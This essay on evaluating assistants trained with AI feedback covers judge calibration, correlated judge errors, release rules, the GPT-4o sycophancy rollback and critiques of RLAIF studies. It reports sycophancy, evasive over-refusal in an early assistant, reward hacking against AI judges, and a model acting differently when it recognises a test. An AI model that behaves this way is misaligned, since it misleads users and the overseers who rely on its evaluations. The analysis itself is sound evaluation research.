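How much this matters is clear from applying the old calibration set, in which people preferred the new version 62% of the time, to two later versions. Both have a true win rate of 50%, but only one of them has changed the judge's error rates:

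| Estimate using the old calibration | Error rates unchanged | Specificity down to 0.40 |
|---|---|---|
| AI verdicts, uncorrected | 60% | 72.5% |
| Corrected win rate | 50% | 75% |
| Prediction-powered, plain | 56% | 68.5% |
| Prediction-powered, best weight | 59% | 65% |
| **True win rate** | **50%** | **50%** |

When only the win rate changes, the corrected win rate is exactly right and the other estimates are too high. When specificity falls, the corrected win rate is the least accurate estimate, and the weighted estimate comes closest to the true win rate. But it comes closest only because it gives the AI verdicts less than half their full weight and so stays near the old human win rate of 62%, which is for a different version of the assistant.

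Lee and colleagues discuss relaxing their assumption so that the error rates can vary with features such as length or style. The company could estimate specificity separately for replies with and without flattery. In the example above, that would fix the correction, because specificity within each group hasn't changed. But this works only for features the company has thought to measure, and the model may pick up one during training that nobody has noticed.

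The other methods have no special provision for a changed win rate. Angelopoulos and colleagues assume that the labelled and unlabelled data come from the same distribution, and Shen and colleagues assume that the same model wrote all the responses. Divekar warns that the correction could work less well if the human-labelled sample goes out of date, and Chen and colleagues leave changes of this kind to future work. None of these papers tests a policy trained against a judge.

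### Calibrating the checkpoint under test

The calibration set must therefore contain replies from the checkpoint the company wants to evaluate. Ratings of replies from an earlier checkpoint or another model can't substitute for ratings of these replies.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that using one calibration set for two models can reverse the result of comparing them. The paper measures a judge's quality by J = q0 + q1 − 1, the divisor in the corrected win rate, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. It compares Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on questions with known answers from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. With Gemma 4 31B as the judge, J was almost the same for both models in mathematics, at 0.64 and 0.67, but in biology it was 0.18 for the Gemma model and 0.53 for the Qwen model. With J this different, the shared calibration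 could give a confidently negative difference in accuracy when the true difference was positive.

Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model before sharing a calibration set. A difference in J close to zero is necessary for sharing but doesn't prove that sharing is safe. In the company's example, J falls from 0.50 to 0.25. With 300 ratings for each checkpoint, the margin of error on that change is about 0.14, so the company would detect it but could easily miss a fall of 0.10.

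Once the company has collected 300 new ratings to check the old calibration, it has no reason to keep the old one and can calibrate on the new ratings directly. All three corrections in the table then give 50% on average. The uncorrected win rate stays as wrong as before, because it doesn't use the ratings. Comparing J is still useful as a warning, because a sharp fall in J suggests that the policy has learned to exploit weaknesses in the reference judge.

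A judge in that state isn't much help even with a fresh calibration. At a specificity of 0.40, r² is only 0.08, well below Arawjo's minimum, and adding the judge's 2,000 verdicts to 300 human ratings gives only about as much precision as 320 human ratings alone. The corrected win rate would have a margin of about 21 points. The company would do better to rely on the human ratings and look for another judge.

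Recalibrating every checkpoint this way would be expensive and unnecessary. The company can use the reference judge's raw win rates to choose a checkpoint, as it did with step 200, and collect human ratings only for the version it might release. To compare two candidates closely, it needs ratings for each. It should pick the calibration messages at random. Calibrating on the replies where the judge and the raters disagreed would make the judge look far worse than it is, though those replies are useful for finding faults.

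Even then, the corrected figure describes only the preferences of people like these raters. If they and the AI judge both favor responses that contain undeserved compliments, the judge's verdicts on those responses will count as correct in the calibration set, and no formula in this section will remove the error.

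## Deciding when the measures disagree

The company's measures now disagree. The reference judge prefers the new version's replies in 66% of comparisons, and the corrected estimate for human raters is 62%. But readers found unsupported praise in 18% of the new replies, up from 4%. The 4-point gap between the judge and the raters could easily be chance, since its margin of error is about 5 points, but chance is very unlikely to explain the 14-point rise in unsupported praise. The judge and the raters may both favor the praise that the readers object to, so the results shouldn't be treated as a vote of two measures against one.

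### When agreement counts for less

Suppose two measures each have a 20% chance of being wrong about whether the new version is better. If their errors are independent, both are wrong 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time. If the errors have a correlation of ρ and each measure is wrong with probability p, the formula is

P(both wrong) = p² + ρ × p(1 − p)

With a correlation of 0.5, this gives 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16, or 12%.

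| Correlation of errors | Both wrong | The measures agree | Share of agreements that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 68% | 6% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 84% | 14% |
| 1 | 20% | 100% | 20% |

When two measures have correlated errors, they agree more often, but their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right. If the correlation is 1, the second measure adds no information.

AI judges' errors are strongly correlated. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each of the 1,000 items had labels from 100 people, and a judge's answer counted as an error if it differed from the majority label. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. By the formula used earlier to discount repeated ratings, nine such judges are equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or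 about 2.2, independent ones. More judges with the same average correlation could not raise that above 1/0.39, or about 2.6.

The majority vote was right on 72.0% of the items, almost the same as the best single judge (71.8%). Kohli estimated that independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. All nine judges agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 29 of them. On a task closer to the company's, choosing the better of two responses, the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.0 independent ones.

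These results may overstate the problem a little. A third of the items were the ones people disagreed about most, and a shared "error" on such an item may be a reading that many people hold. A panel also still protects against choosing a bad judge, because nobody can identify the best one without knowing the right answers.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern on a larger scale in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, which compared 71 models' answers to the same multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random picks among the wrong options. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even across developers, so there is little reason to expect newer judges to be more independent.

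Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés suited job descriptions, a task with no answer key. They measured how closely the models' differences from human ratings were correlated. For a typical pair of models from different developers, the correlation was about 0.65, and sharing a developer added only about 0.02. A reference judge from another developer is still less likely to share the labeller's particular preferences, but its errors won't be independent. Part of the 0.65 comes from the human ratings, though, because if a person rates a résumé too harshly, every model will seem too generous.

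The company can estimate the correlation between its own judges' errors. Suppose a second reference judge also compares the 300 calibration pairs. Each judge differs from the human rater on 23% of the pairs, and both differ on 14%. The correlation of their errors is (0.14 − 0.23²)/(0.23 × 0.77), or about 0.49. Some of this will be due to raters with unusual tastes, who make both judges look wrong on the same pairs.

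Agreement between measures is most informative when they would fail for different reasons. AI judges and human raters could both reward praise, but that preference couldn't make the assistant's answers to factual questions more accurate.

### Comparing several qualities by several methods

Two methods can also agree because both are measuring the wrong quality. In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (1959), the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed checking for this by measuring at least two traits with at least two methods and comparing all the correlations. Scores for the same trait by different methods should be clearly related, and more closely related than scores for different traits, even when those were measured by the same method.

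The company could have the reference judge and a group of people each score 200 replies for warmth and for flattery. The correlations might be:

| Scores compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Warmth, judge with people | 0.45 |
| Flattery, judge with people | 0.42 |
| Warmth with flattery, both scored by the judge | 0.70 |
| Warmth with flattery, both scored by people | 0.25 |
| Judge's warmth with people's flattery | 0.40 |
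| Judge's flattery with people's warmth | 0.38 |

The judge's warmth scores correlate almost as closely with people's flattery scores (0.40) as with their warmth scores (0.45). The judge also tends to give the same replies high scores for both qualities (0.70), whereas people mostly tell them apart. A company that calculated only the 0.45 would conclude that the judge recognises warmth reasonably well. However many replies it scores, this judge can't show whether the assistant has become warm without flattery.

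We should expect some relationship between the two qualities, because warm replies probably contain more praise. Campbell and Fiske's comparison shows when a judge links two qualities far more tightly than people do, but it doesn't show how much of a link is too much.

### What each pattern allows the company to claim

Most combinations of results have more than one possible cause, so each calls for a further test before the company settles on an explanation.

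| Pattern | Likely causes | Next test | Claim still allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training reward up, reference score flat | The policy exploits the training judge, or the reference judge can't detect the improvement | Read the replies with the largest reward leads, and try the reference judge on pairs with an obvious difference | Training raised the reward it aimed at |
| AI judges up, people flat | The judges share a preference for length or praise, people's tastes differ, or there are too few ratings | Check the margin of error, then compare results for replies of equal length and for different groups of raters | AI judges prefer the new version, and the study found no clear preference among people |
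| Raters pleased, expert readers uneasy | The replies flatter, the harm appears later, or the readers dislike the style | Name the fault and count it in both versions, with the versions hidden | Raters prefer the new replies, but it is uncertain whether the replies are better |
| All up | The replies are better, or every measure shares a bias or omits the same quality | Test for side effects, and follow users over several weeks | People like these raters prefer the new replies, and the faults tested for did not increase |

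A flat result may just mean the study was too small, so the company should call people's preferences flat only if the interval is narrow enough to rule out any improvement it would care about.

Evaluators are most likely to accept the last pattern too quickly. Liu, Yu and colleagues' Llama policy scored well on every measure, although it had only learned to write text that AI judges overrate. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run, the reference judges preferred the trained model only when they used the rubric it was trained on.

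### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case in which users liked a model but experts were uneasy about it is an update to GPT-4o, a model OpenAI used in ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update, then withdrew it within days. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains how that happened.

OpenAI built such updates by testing many small changes separately and then combining them. This update changed how the model used memory, fresher data and user feedback, and each change had looked beneficial on its own. One added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The thumbs ratings probably made the sycophancy worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable replies.

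Before the launch, offline evaluations, including those of behaviour, generally looked good. OpenAI also gave the update to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares groups using different versions, and they seemed to like it. Expert testers on OpenAI's staff had talked with the model at length, in what the company informally calls "vibe checks". Some worried about the change in tone and style, and some said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they didn't identify sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but none of the evaluations it used for release decisions tracked sycophancy.

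OpenAI therefore had to decide whether to trust the favourable measurements or a few people's unease. It launched the new version because users had responded well, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

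OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter first statement, attributed the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. In its fuller account of 2 May, OpenAI said that problems with personality, reliability, deception or hallucination can now block a launch, even if the A/B tests look good and the only evidence of a problem is a proxy measure or a qualitative judgment. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, give hands-on testing more weight and publish known limitations with each update. It planned to let volunteers try some versions early.

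The reward in this case combined several sources, including measures of correctness, helpfulness, safety and what users liked, so the episode is evidence about evaluation rather than about the effects of AI feedback alone. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and described no experiment that removed the changes one at a time, so the cause of the sycophancy remains uncertain. The reason the evaluation failed is much clearer. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, puts the number of signals OpenAI checked on the order of hundreds, but agreement among them offers little reassurance if none of them measures the fault.

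The A/B test had a different weakness. Lambert quotes the AI researcher John Schulman's view that sycophancy probably results when the person who writes a prompt also judges the response. The novelist may enjoy hearing that her page is extraordinary, but a stranger comparing the same replies does not. The company's hired raters may therefore resist flattery better than its users would, so neither group's approval reliably predicts the other's. If the company also runs an A/B test, it should report the test results separately from the raters' judgments.

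### Should unease be enough to stop a release?

The main argument for letting qualitative warnings block a release is that an experienced reader can react to a fault that nobody has thought to measure. In OpenAI's case, these warnings were the only ones. Releasing a bad update can also do much more harm than delaying a good one. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI.

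However, this is one case, and it became famous because the release went badly. OpenAI did not publish how often its testers had felt uneasy about models that turned out to be fine. Lambert thinks models that feel odd are common, and says it can be so hard to work out what is wrong with one that developers doubt their own reactions.

The rate of false alarms matters, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 10 of every 100 candidate versions have a serious fault that the measurements miss. Expert readers feel uneasy about 70% of these faulty versions and about 20% of the 90 sound ones. They will raise 7 justified warnings and 18 false alarms, so 28% of their warnings will be right. A veto would still be worthwhile if releasing a faulty version did more than about 2.6 times (18/7) as much harm as blocking a sound one.

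A better rule is to pause the release after a warning and run a test aimed at the suspected fault. If that test catches 80% of the faulty versions that drew a warning and wrongly fails 5% of the sound ones, the company will block between 5 and 6 faulty versions and about 1 sound one. Most of the 18 false alarms will cause only a short delay.

A veto can also be arbitrary. Someone who dislikes effusive assistants could present that taste as expert judgment and block every version trained to be warm. OpenAI's testers are model designers who know its Model Spec well, which makes their reactions more relevant but probably also more alike. Unease among five of them may therefore be weaker evidence than it seems. The company can reduce both problems by requiring each warning to cite particular replies, and by having someone who doesn't know about the warning count how often the fault appears in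 both versions.

If nobody can name the fault, the company could extend the pause for a fixed period and recruit readers from different backgrounds. If they find nothing, a manager who isn't responsible for the launch date should decide and record the reasons. The company would also benefit from logging every warning, including those the manager overruled, and how each version later performed. After a few years, it could estimate its own rate of false alarms instead of using invented numbers.

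### How laboratories measure tone in 2026

OpenAI's Model Spec Evals now include scores for tone. Anthropic uses a broad automated audit. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (one model with different safeguards) describes about 4,100 sessions for each model tested. An AI investigator sets up simulated situations and plays the user, and an AI judge scores the results on several dozen qualities. One is sycophancy, defined as unprompted and excessive praise, agreement or contrition. Another is warmth, a positive attitude towards the user that can include disagreement. The judge also gives a "wet blanket" score for a tone that is too discouraging, dismissive or moralizing.

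Scoring sycophancy, warmth and wet-blanket behavior separately reveals trade-offs. Mythos 5.1 was less sycophantic than earlier models, but it was also less warm than Mythos 5 and more of a wet blanket. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5, released in June 2026, was much less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but gave slightly more wet-blanket responses. Those two changes could have cancelled out in a single score for tone.

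In Campbell and Fiske's terms, though, the audit measures many traits by one method. Mythos 5 was the judge, so it was grading its own conversations when it rated itself warmer than its successor, Mythos 5.1. Simple favouritism is unlikely, because it often gave Mythos 5.1 better scores on other character traits. But a model may well rate its own manner as warm. Anthropic checks whether models grade a transcript more leniently if they believe Claude wrote it, and found a difference of about 0.1 points out of 10 for Mythos 5.1. That check can't detect a judge that favours a familiar style regardless of who it believes wrote the transcript.

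Experts also read hundreds of transcripts, so the audit isn't the only evidence. Anthropic uses the audit scores mainly to compare models and lists blind spots, including unrealistic scenarios, very long interactions and languages other than English. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the company has since broadened its testing to longer tasks and scenarios modelled on real incidents.

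All the audit's scores could share an error if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. In one simulated conversation, Mythos 5.1 responded well to a user who had become heavily dependent on it, but Anthropic's analysis of the model's internal activity suggested that it regarded the conversation as a graded exercise. For the newer Mythos 5.2, the same kind of analysis connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that the company gave little or no estimate of how this changed the model's behaviour. A warm reply in a test is weaker evidence if nobody knows whether the model would have written it for a real user.

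The role of staff impressions is less settled. According to *Section 7*, a summary of part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic offered employees' observations about that model's personality as illustrations, not as evidence. Yet Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) cites testers' impression that the new models communicate more clearly. A developer that relies on favourable impressions in an announcement should give unfavourable ones the same weight when deciding whether to release a model.

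### Rules to fix before the results arrive

A company that sees its results first can find a reason to trust the favourable ones. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, makes the related complaint that dangerous-capability scores rise with each Anthropic model, yet the company judges them too low for a stricter category without telling readers what score would be high enough. Tone is a less dangerous matter, but the company should still write down and date its rules before anyone sees the results.

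One rule should specify the main measure. For a claim about what readers prefer, that measure is the human win rate, with AI verdicts added only through the corrected estimate. The company might require the win rate's whole 95% interval to lie above 50%.

Other rules should set limits that a version must meet regardless of its win rate. The company might allow unsupported praise to rise by at most 5 percentage points, and set a similar limit for factual errors. A version should pass only if the upper end of the interval for the rise is below the limit. Otherwise a bad version could pass because the study was too small to detect the fault. With 200 replies from each version and unsupported praise in 4% of both, the upper end would be about 4 points, which passes. Meeting a 2-point limit with the same rates of unsupported praise would take about 740 replies from each version.

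If every available measure must improve, good versions will often fail. If each of four measures correctly passes a good version 90% of the time and their errors are independent, all four will pass it only 66% of the time. The company should choose a few requirements that matter and use the remaining measures to decide what to investigate.

The rules also have to cover repeated attempts. If a version that is no better than the old one has a 2.5% chance of passing, there is a 12% chance that at least one of five such versions will pass. Each new attempt therefore needs fresh messages, and the company should report how many versions it tested.

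Outsiders can check the decision only if the company's report includes:

- the definition of warmth, the rules set in advance and any later changes to them
- the training judge, the AI labeller behind it, the reference judges and any relationship between these models
- how the company chose the checkpoint and the test messages, and how many versions it tried
- who the human raters were, what instructions they received and how often they agreed
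- the raw and corrected win rates with their margins of error, and the judge's sensitivity, specificity and r²
- every fault the readers counted, including those that did not increase
- every qualitative warning, what the company did about it and who made the final decision
- what the evaluation did not cover, such as long conversations or later benefit to users

Under these rules, the version from step 200 passes on preference, because its interval runs from about 57% to 67%. It fails on flattery, because unsupported praise rose by between 8 and 20 points. The company can report that people preferred the new replies, but it can't claim to have made the assistant warm without flattery, and it shouldn't release this version.

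## Checking two published claims about AI feedback

The checks that the company ran on its assistant also work on published results. People usually cite two early papers as evidence that AI feedback works. *Constitutional AI* (Bai et al.) claimed to have produced an assistant that was less harmful without being evasive. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee et al., first released in 2023) found AI feedback about as good as human feedback. The models in both papers are now several generations old, but people still make the same claims. A 2026 survey by Liu and colleagues repeats that AI feedback can match human feedback on summaries and dialogue at a much lower cost.

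### A less harmful assistant that doesn't dodge questions

Bai and colleagues wanted to fix a fault in an earlier assistant, which they had trained on human feedback to be helpful and harmless. It often gave canned replies such as "I can't answer that" on sensitive subjects, because crowdworkers had rewarded evasive answers to harmful requests.

The new assistant's training had two stages. In the first, a model criticised and rewrote its own harmful answers, and a pretrained model learned to imitate the rewritten versions. The second was reinforcement learning, using 182,831 AI-labelled comparisons for harmlessness and 135,296 human-labelled ones for helpfulness.

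For the evaluation, crowdworkers chatted with two models at a time and picked the better reply at each turn. They made 10,274 comparisons for helpfulness and 8,135 for harmlessness, spread over 24 checkpoints. Each comparison involves two checkpoints, so that is about 860 and 680 per checkpoint on average. Bai and colleagues converted the choices into Elo scores, a rating system from chess that amounts to the Bradley-Terry model on a different scale:

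P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(Elo of A − Elo of B)/400))

A lead of 100 points means a win rate of 64%, and 200 points means 76%. The models trained on AI feedback scored clearly higher for harmlessness than those trained on human feedback, with little loss of helpfulness. Bai and colleagues plotted the scores but did not list them in a table, so the order of the models is easier to check than the size of the gaps.

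This was a better evaluation than many later ones because human crowdworkers did the judging, wrote new conversations for it, and compared checkpoints from throughout training. The problem is that Bai and colleagues told them to prefer a reply that explained its objections over one that avoided the subject when the two were equally harmless.

Suppose raters compare 100 pairs of replies, one from a new model and one from another model, and each model gives the more harmless reply in 20 pairs. In the other 60, the replies are equally harmless, but only the new model explains its refusal. If raters split those 60 evenly, the new model wins 50% of the time and has no Elo lead. If they follow the instruction and prefer the explained refusals, it wins 80% of the time and leads by about 240 Elo points, even though the two models are equally harmless.

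The instruction is reasonable, since an assistant that refuses to discuss anything difficult isn't much use. Bai and colleagues disclosed it prominently, but it was new. The human-feedback model had learned from labels by crowdworkers who only had to pick the more harmless reply, so its training rewarded the evasiveness that the evaluation penalised.

A separate measurement suggests how much this mattered. Bai and colleagues trained a language model to predict, on a scale from 0 to 4, how successfully a user had got an assistant to produce something harmful. By this measure, the human-feedback model became steadily less harmful during training. Yet its Elo score for harmlessness fell in the later stages, and they think this was probably because the model was becoming more evasive.

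The AI-feedback model also began reinforcement learning after imitating the rewritten answers, whereas the human-feedback model began it as a plain pretrained model. The crowdworkers who made the final comparisons came from a different company than those who had labelled the training data. The experiment therefore shows that the whole method worked, but not that AI labels were better than human ones. To test that, Bai and colleagues would have needed a human-feedback model that had the same starting point and was trained on labels collected under the new instruction.

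They also wrote that the new assistant was "virtually never evasive" and supported this with sample responses. Readers who didn't know which model wrote each reply could have tested the claim directly by counting the evasive replies from both models.

Reading the outputs revealed a fault that the Elo scores don't show. Models trained for too long could become "overly harsh" in response to harmful requests, or add boilerplate such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of their replies. One model, asked whether white people are superior to other races, firmly rejected the idea and then told the user, "You are valued and worthy exactly as you are." Rewording the principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help, as did replacing the labeller's near-certain verdicts with probabilities between 40% and 60%. Bai and colleagues judged both remedies by impression and didn't count how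 often the stock phrases appeared before and after.

Overtraining can also produce faults that are harder to spot than boilerplate. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) describes a policy that, a little over halfway through training, began to persuade its AI judge with confident but unsound reasoning. In one case, it took a shortcut to the wrong answer in a puzzle about the order in which a secretary types letters.

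### What happened when others used the recipe

*Constitution or Collapse?* (Zhang, 2025) repeated both stages with Llama 3-8B, which is much smaller than the original 52-billion-parameter model. GPT-4o supplied the AI labels, and the model learned from them by direct preference optimization (DPO), which doesn't use a separate reward model. The share of harmful requests that succeeded fell from 71% to 42%. The MT-Bench score also fell, from 6.05 to 5.46 out of 10. Most of that loss was in the second of each task's two turns, where the score dropped by one point.

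So the gain in harmlessness reappeared, but helpfulness dropped noticeably. The model also began to end some replies with the same polite farewell over and over, including "Have a great day! :)". Zhang traced this to repeated emojis in the rewritten answers from the supervised stage, so the AI labels probably didn't cause it. The study had no model trained on human feedback for comparison, so it can't settle whether AI labels are better than human ones either.

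Williams (2024), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback*, copied the reinforcement learning stage as a baseline and tried to improve on it. Williams replaced the single reward model with about a dozen, each trained to score one quality, such as factuality, empathy or sycophancy, and combined their scores. Crowdworkers who chatted with both versions of Llama-2-7B preferred the new one by a large margin.

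GPT-4-Turbo also compared the versions, but it couldn't declare a tie. Its win rate for the new version was about equal to the crowdworkers' wins and ties combined, which Williams took to mean that it was a reasonably accurate stand-in for people. That is a generous reading, because matching the combined figure amounts to counting every tie as a win for the new version. Suppose people preferred the new version 50% of the time, the old one 30% of the time and neither 20% of the time. The AI judge's win rate for the new version would be 70%, whereas counting each tie as half a win gives 60%. The AI judge would then put the new version 20 points above an even split instead of 10.

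### AI labels against human labels

Lee and colleagues compared the two kinds of label more cleanly. They took pairs of responses that people had already compared, had an AI model compare them again, and trained one reward model on each set of labels. The policies then started from the same model and went through the same reinforcement learning, so almost the only difference was whether the labels came from people or the AI model.

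The labeller was PaLM 2 L, the largest of a family of Google models, and the policies and reward models were the much smaller PaLM 2 XS. The three tasks were summarising Reddit posts, giving helpful replies and giving harmless replies. For the first two tasks, people ranked the responses from best to worst, without ties. For the third, they rated each response as harmless or harmful.

The trained policies wrote longer summaries than the starting model (about 160 characters against 132), so Lee and colleagues also estimated what the results would have been if the summaries had been the same length.

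| Human evaluation | As measured | Adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|
| **Summaries, win rates** | | |
| AI feedback against the starting model | 71% | 59% |
| Human feedback against the starting model | 73% | 61% |
| AI feedback against human feedback | 50% | 47% |
| **Helpful replies, win rates** | | |
| AI feedback against the starting model | 63% | 61% |
| Human feedback against the starting model | 64% | 61% |
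| AI feedback against human feedback | 52% | 50% |
| **Harmless replies, share rated harmless** | | |
| Starting model | 64% | 64% |
| Human feedback | 76% | 78% |
| AI feedback | 88% | 91% |

Models trained on either kind of feedback did better than the starting model, although adjusting for length removes more than half of their lead on summaries. Some of the extra length may have been useful detail, so the fairest figure is probably between those in the two columns.

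The 12-point advantage of AI feedback in harmless replies is too large to be chance. Even with only 200 replies from each policy, the margin of error would be about 7 points. But a policy that refused every request would be rated 100% harmless, so this result doesn't measure evasiveness, which Bai and colleagues had set out to fix.

Lee and colleagues chose their checkpoints much as the company did. They picked four with high rewards, had a language model compare each with the starting model, and read a dozen examples. They then used fresh prompts for the human evaluation. The trained policies often ended their summaries with extra full stops and spaces, possibly a form of reward hacking, and Lee and colleagues removed these before the raters saw them. This kept the raters' attention on the content, but it made the policies look slightly better than they were by hiding a fault that the training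 had probably caused.

They also read the summaries themselves and noticed differences that the win rates didn't show. The human-feedback policy sometimes made up plausible details, such as giving a writer's age as 20 when the post didn't mention it. The AI-feedback policy was sometimes less fluent, with run-on sentences, and ended several summaries with "How do I get over this?" although the posts hadn't asked that. When people ranked 70 pairs for accuracy, coverage and coherence without knowing which policy wrote which summary, the differences weren't statistically significant. With so few pairs, even a 60% preference would probably have gone undetected.

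### Why a tie doesn't show equivalence

Lee and colleagues wrote that people preferred the two policies equally, and explained in a footnote that the win rate was not significantly different from 50%. These are different claims. If 20 comparisons split ten to ten, the difference isn't significant either, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 28% to 72%, so one policy could be far better than the other without the study detecting it.

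To show equivalence, researchers have to decide in advance how large a difference would matter, then show that the whole interval contains only smaller differences. If a preference of up to 55% is too small to matter, the interval has to fit between 45% and 55%.

Whether it does depends on the number of comparisons, which Lee and colleagues gave only for the whole project. They collected about 2,000 rating instances, each with one prompt and several responses, and three people rated each instance. The raters' level of agreement implies a correlation of about 0.5 between any two of them, so three ratings are worth about 3/(1 + 2 × 0.5), or 1.5 independent ones. With n instances, the interval is

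win rate ± 1.96 × √(0.25 / (1.5 × n))

The table shows the result for several possible values of n. The helpful-reply test set had only about 700 prompts, so that task could not have used more.

| Rating instances | Margin of error (points) | Summaries | Helpful replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 5.7 | 44% to 56% | 46% to 58% |
| 500 | 3.6 | 46% to 54% | 48% to 56% |
| 700 | 3.0 | 47% to 53% | 49% to 55% |

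With 500 instances, the policies would count as equivalent for summaries but not for helpful replies, and with 200 they would not count as equivalent for either. If the true win rate is exactly 50%, it takes about 1,050 independent comparisons to have an 80% chance of showing that any difference is within 5 points, and about 6,600 for the same chance of showing that it is within 2 points.

The study therefore supports a weaker claim than the one people usually cite. For summaries and helpful replies, raters preferred both trained policies to the starting model, and neither kind of label was much better than the other. Raters could still prefer either trained policy to the other 53% or 54% of the time.

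Matching human labels is also a low standard if the labels are poor. Williams fitted a formula to the human choices in the Anthropic data, which Lee and colleagues had used for dialogue, and the result implied that people tended to choose the more sycophantic reply. If so, an AI labeller that agreed perfectly with those choices would train a policy to be sycophantic.

### The same question at equal cost

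A more recent comparison accounts for the much higher cost of human labels. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) spent the same amount on human and synthetic data and trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on each. For helpfulness, $200 bought 153 human-labelled pairs or about 19,600 synthetic ones. An AI judge then compared the trained models' responses with reference responses on 2,048 test prompts.

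The synthetic data did at least as well as the human data at every budget where both were tested, up to $1,000. Most of its benefit came from the first few hundred dollars. For summaries, the human data never caught up. For helpfulness, the best human data became competitive only at $13,000, where it overtook the synthetic data for two of the three models.

This supports the practical case for AI feedback but doesn't replicate the tie. The synthetic pairs differed from the human ones in prompts and responses as well as labels, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the labels the way Lee and colleagues did. Its human evidence is also weaker. Two of the researchers checked the judge on 50 pairs per task. On the summaries, they agreed with each other only 60% of the time (kappa 0.21), so the judge's agreement with them is weak evidence of its accuracy.

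Both studies found that the source of human data matters. Banerjee and colleagues also trained on preferences inferred from Reddit votes, and all three models ended up worse than before training. Lee and colleagues had tried the same dataset and found no meaningful improvement from either kind of label once they adjusted for length. Combining human and AI data did not help in either study. In one case, mixtures gave a win rate of 52% to 56% for summaries, compared with 59% for human data alone and 72% for synthetic data alone.

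### Good feedback or a weak starting point?

A model trained on AI feedback can beat its starting model because the feedback is good or because the starting model is poor. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, suspected the latter. In many open projects at the time, a model first learned to imitate answers by GPT-3.5 and then trained on the preferences of GPT-4, a much stronger model. It might have done just as well by imitating GPT-4 from the start.

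They tested this on several base models with a fixed set of prompts. In the usual procedure, each model imitated GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of the prompts and then trained on GPT-4's preferences between answers to the rest. In the alternative, each model imitated GPT-4's answers to all of the prompts. GPT-4 then judged the trained models' answers to 805 instructions from AlpacaEval.

AI feedback added more than 10 points to the win rate of most models trained on GPT-3.5's answers. But models trained only on GPT-4's answers, without the feedback stage, did as well or better in every case. When GPT-4 supplied both the answers and the preferences, the feedback stage added little or nothing. The pattern was the same when Claude replaced GPT-4.

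Sharma and colleagues illustrate a possible reason with a simulation with 100 possible answers. The strong model's answers rank around the 80th percentile and the weak model's around the 40th. Feedback on the weak model's answers can only favour the best of what it already writes, whereas imitation trains it directly on the strong model's answers. The weak model rarely writes anything as good as the strong model's typical answer on its own.

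GPT-4 both supplied the preferences and judged the results, using the same prompt, which is a clear weakness in the evaluation. This should have favoured the models trained on its preferences, but GPT-4 may also have favoured the models that imitated it. The preference-trained models didn't win, and this finding is stronger only if the first advantage was larger, which the results don't show. It would have helped to have Claude judge the models trained with GPT-4 and GPT-4 judge those trained with Claude, or to use human raters.

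The same doubt applies to Lee and colleagues' result. Their starting model for summaries was trained on Reddit users' summaries, and raters preferred the AI-feedback policy's summaries to the Reddit users' 79% of the time. Training the model to imitate PaLM 2 L's summaries might have worked equally well, but they did not test that.

In another experiment, on helpful replies, they had the starting model grade its own responses during training. People preferred the resulting policy to the starting model 66% of the time. This result is harder to dismiss because there was no stronger model to imitate. The improvement must have come from the feedback stage, though some of it may have been in length or style.

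Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, provide further evidence that models can learn something from preferences that they can't learn from imitation. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on pairs of responses from weaker models. Imitating the better response in each pair lowered its average score on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1. Learning to prefer that response to the worse one raised the score to 64.5, apparently because the model could learn how to improve from the difference between the two responses, even though both were mediocre.

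But their results don't show that the AI judge matters much. Scoring responses with GPT-4o for Tülu 3 had cost about $10,000. Geng and colleagues dropped those scores and always preferred the response from a 3-billion-parameter model to the one from a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The resulting model matched Tülu 3 on average across 11 benchmarks. Most of those benchmarks test things like knowledge and mathematics, so a rule this crude may not work for tone.

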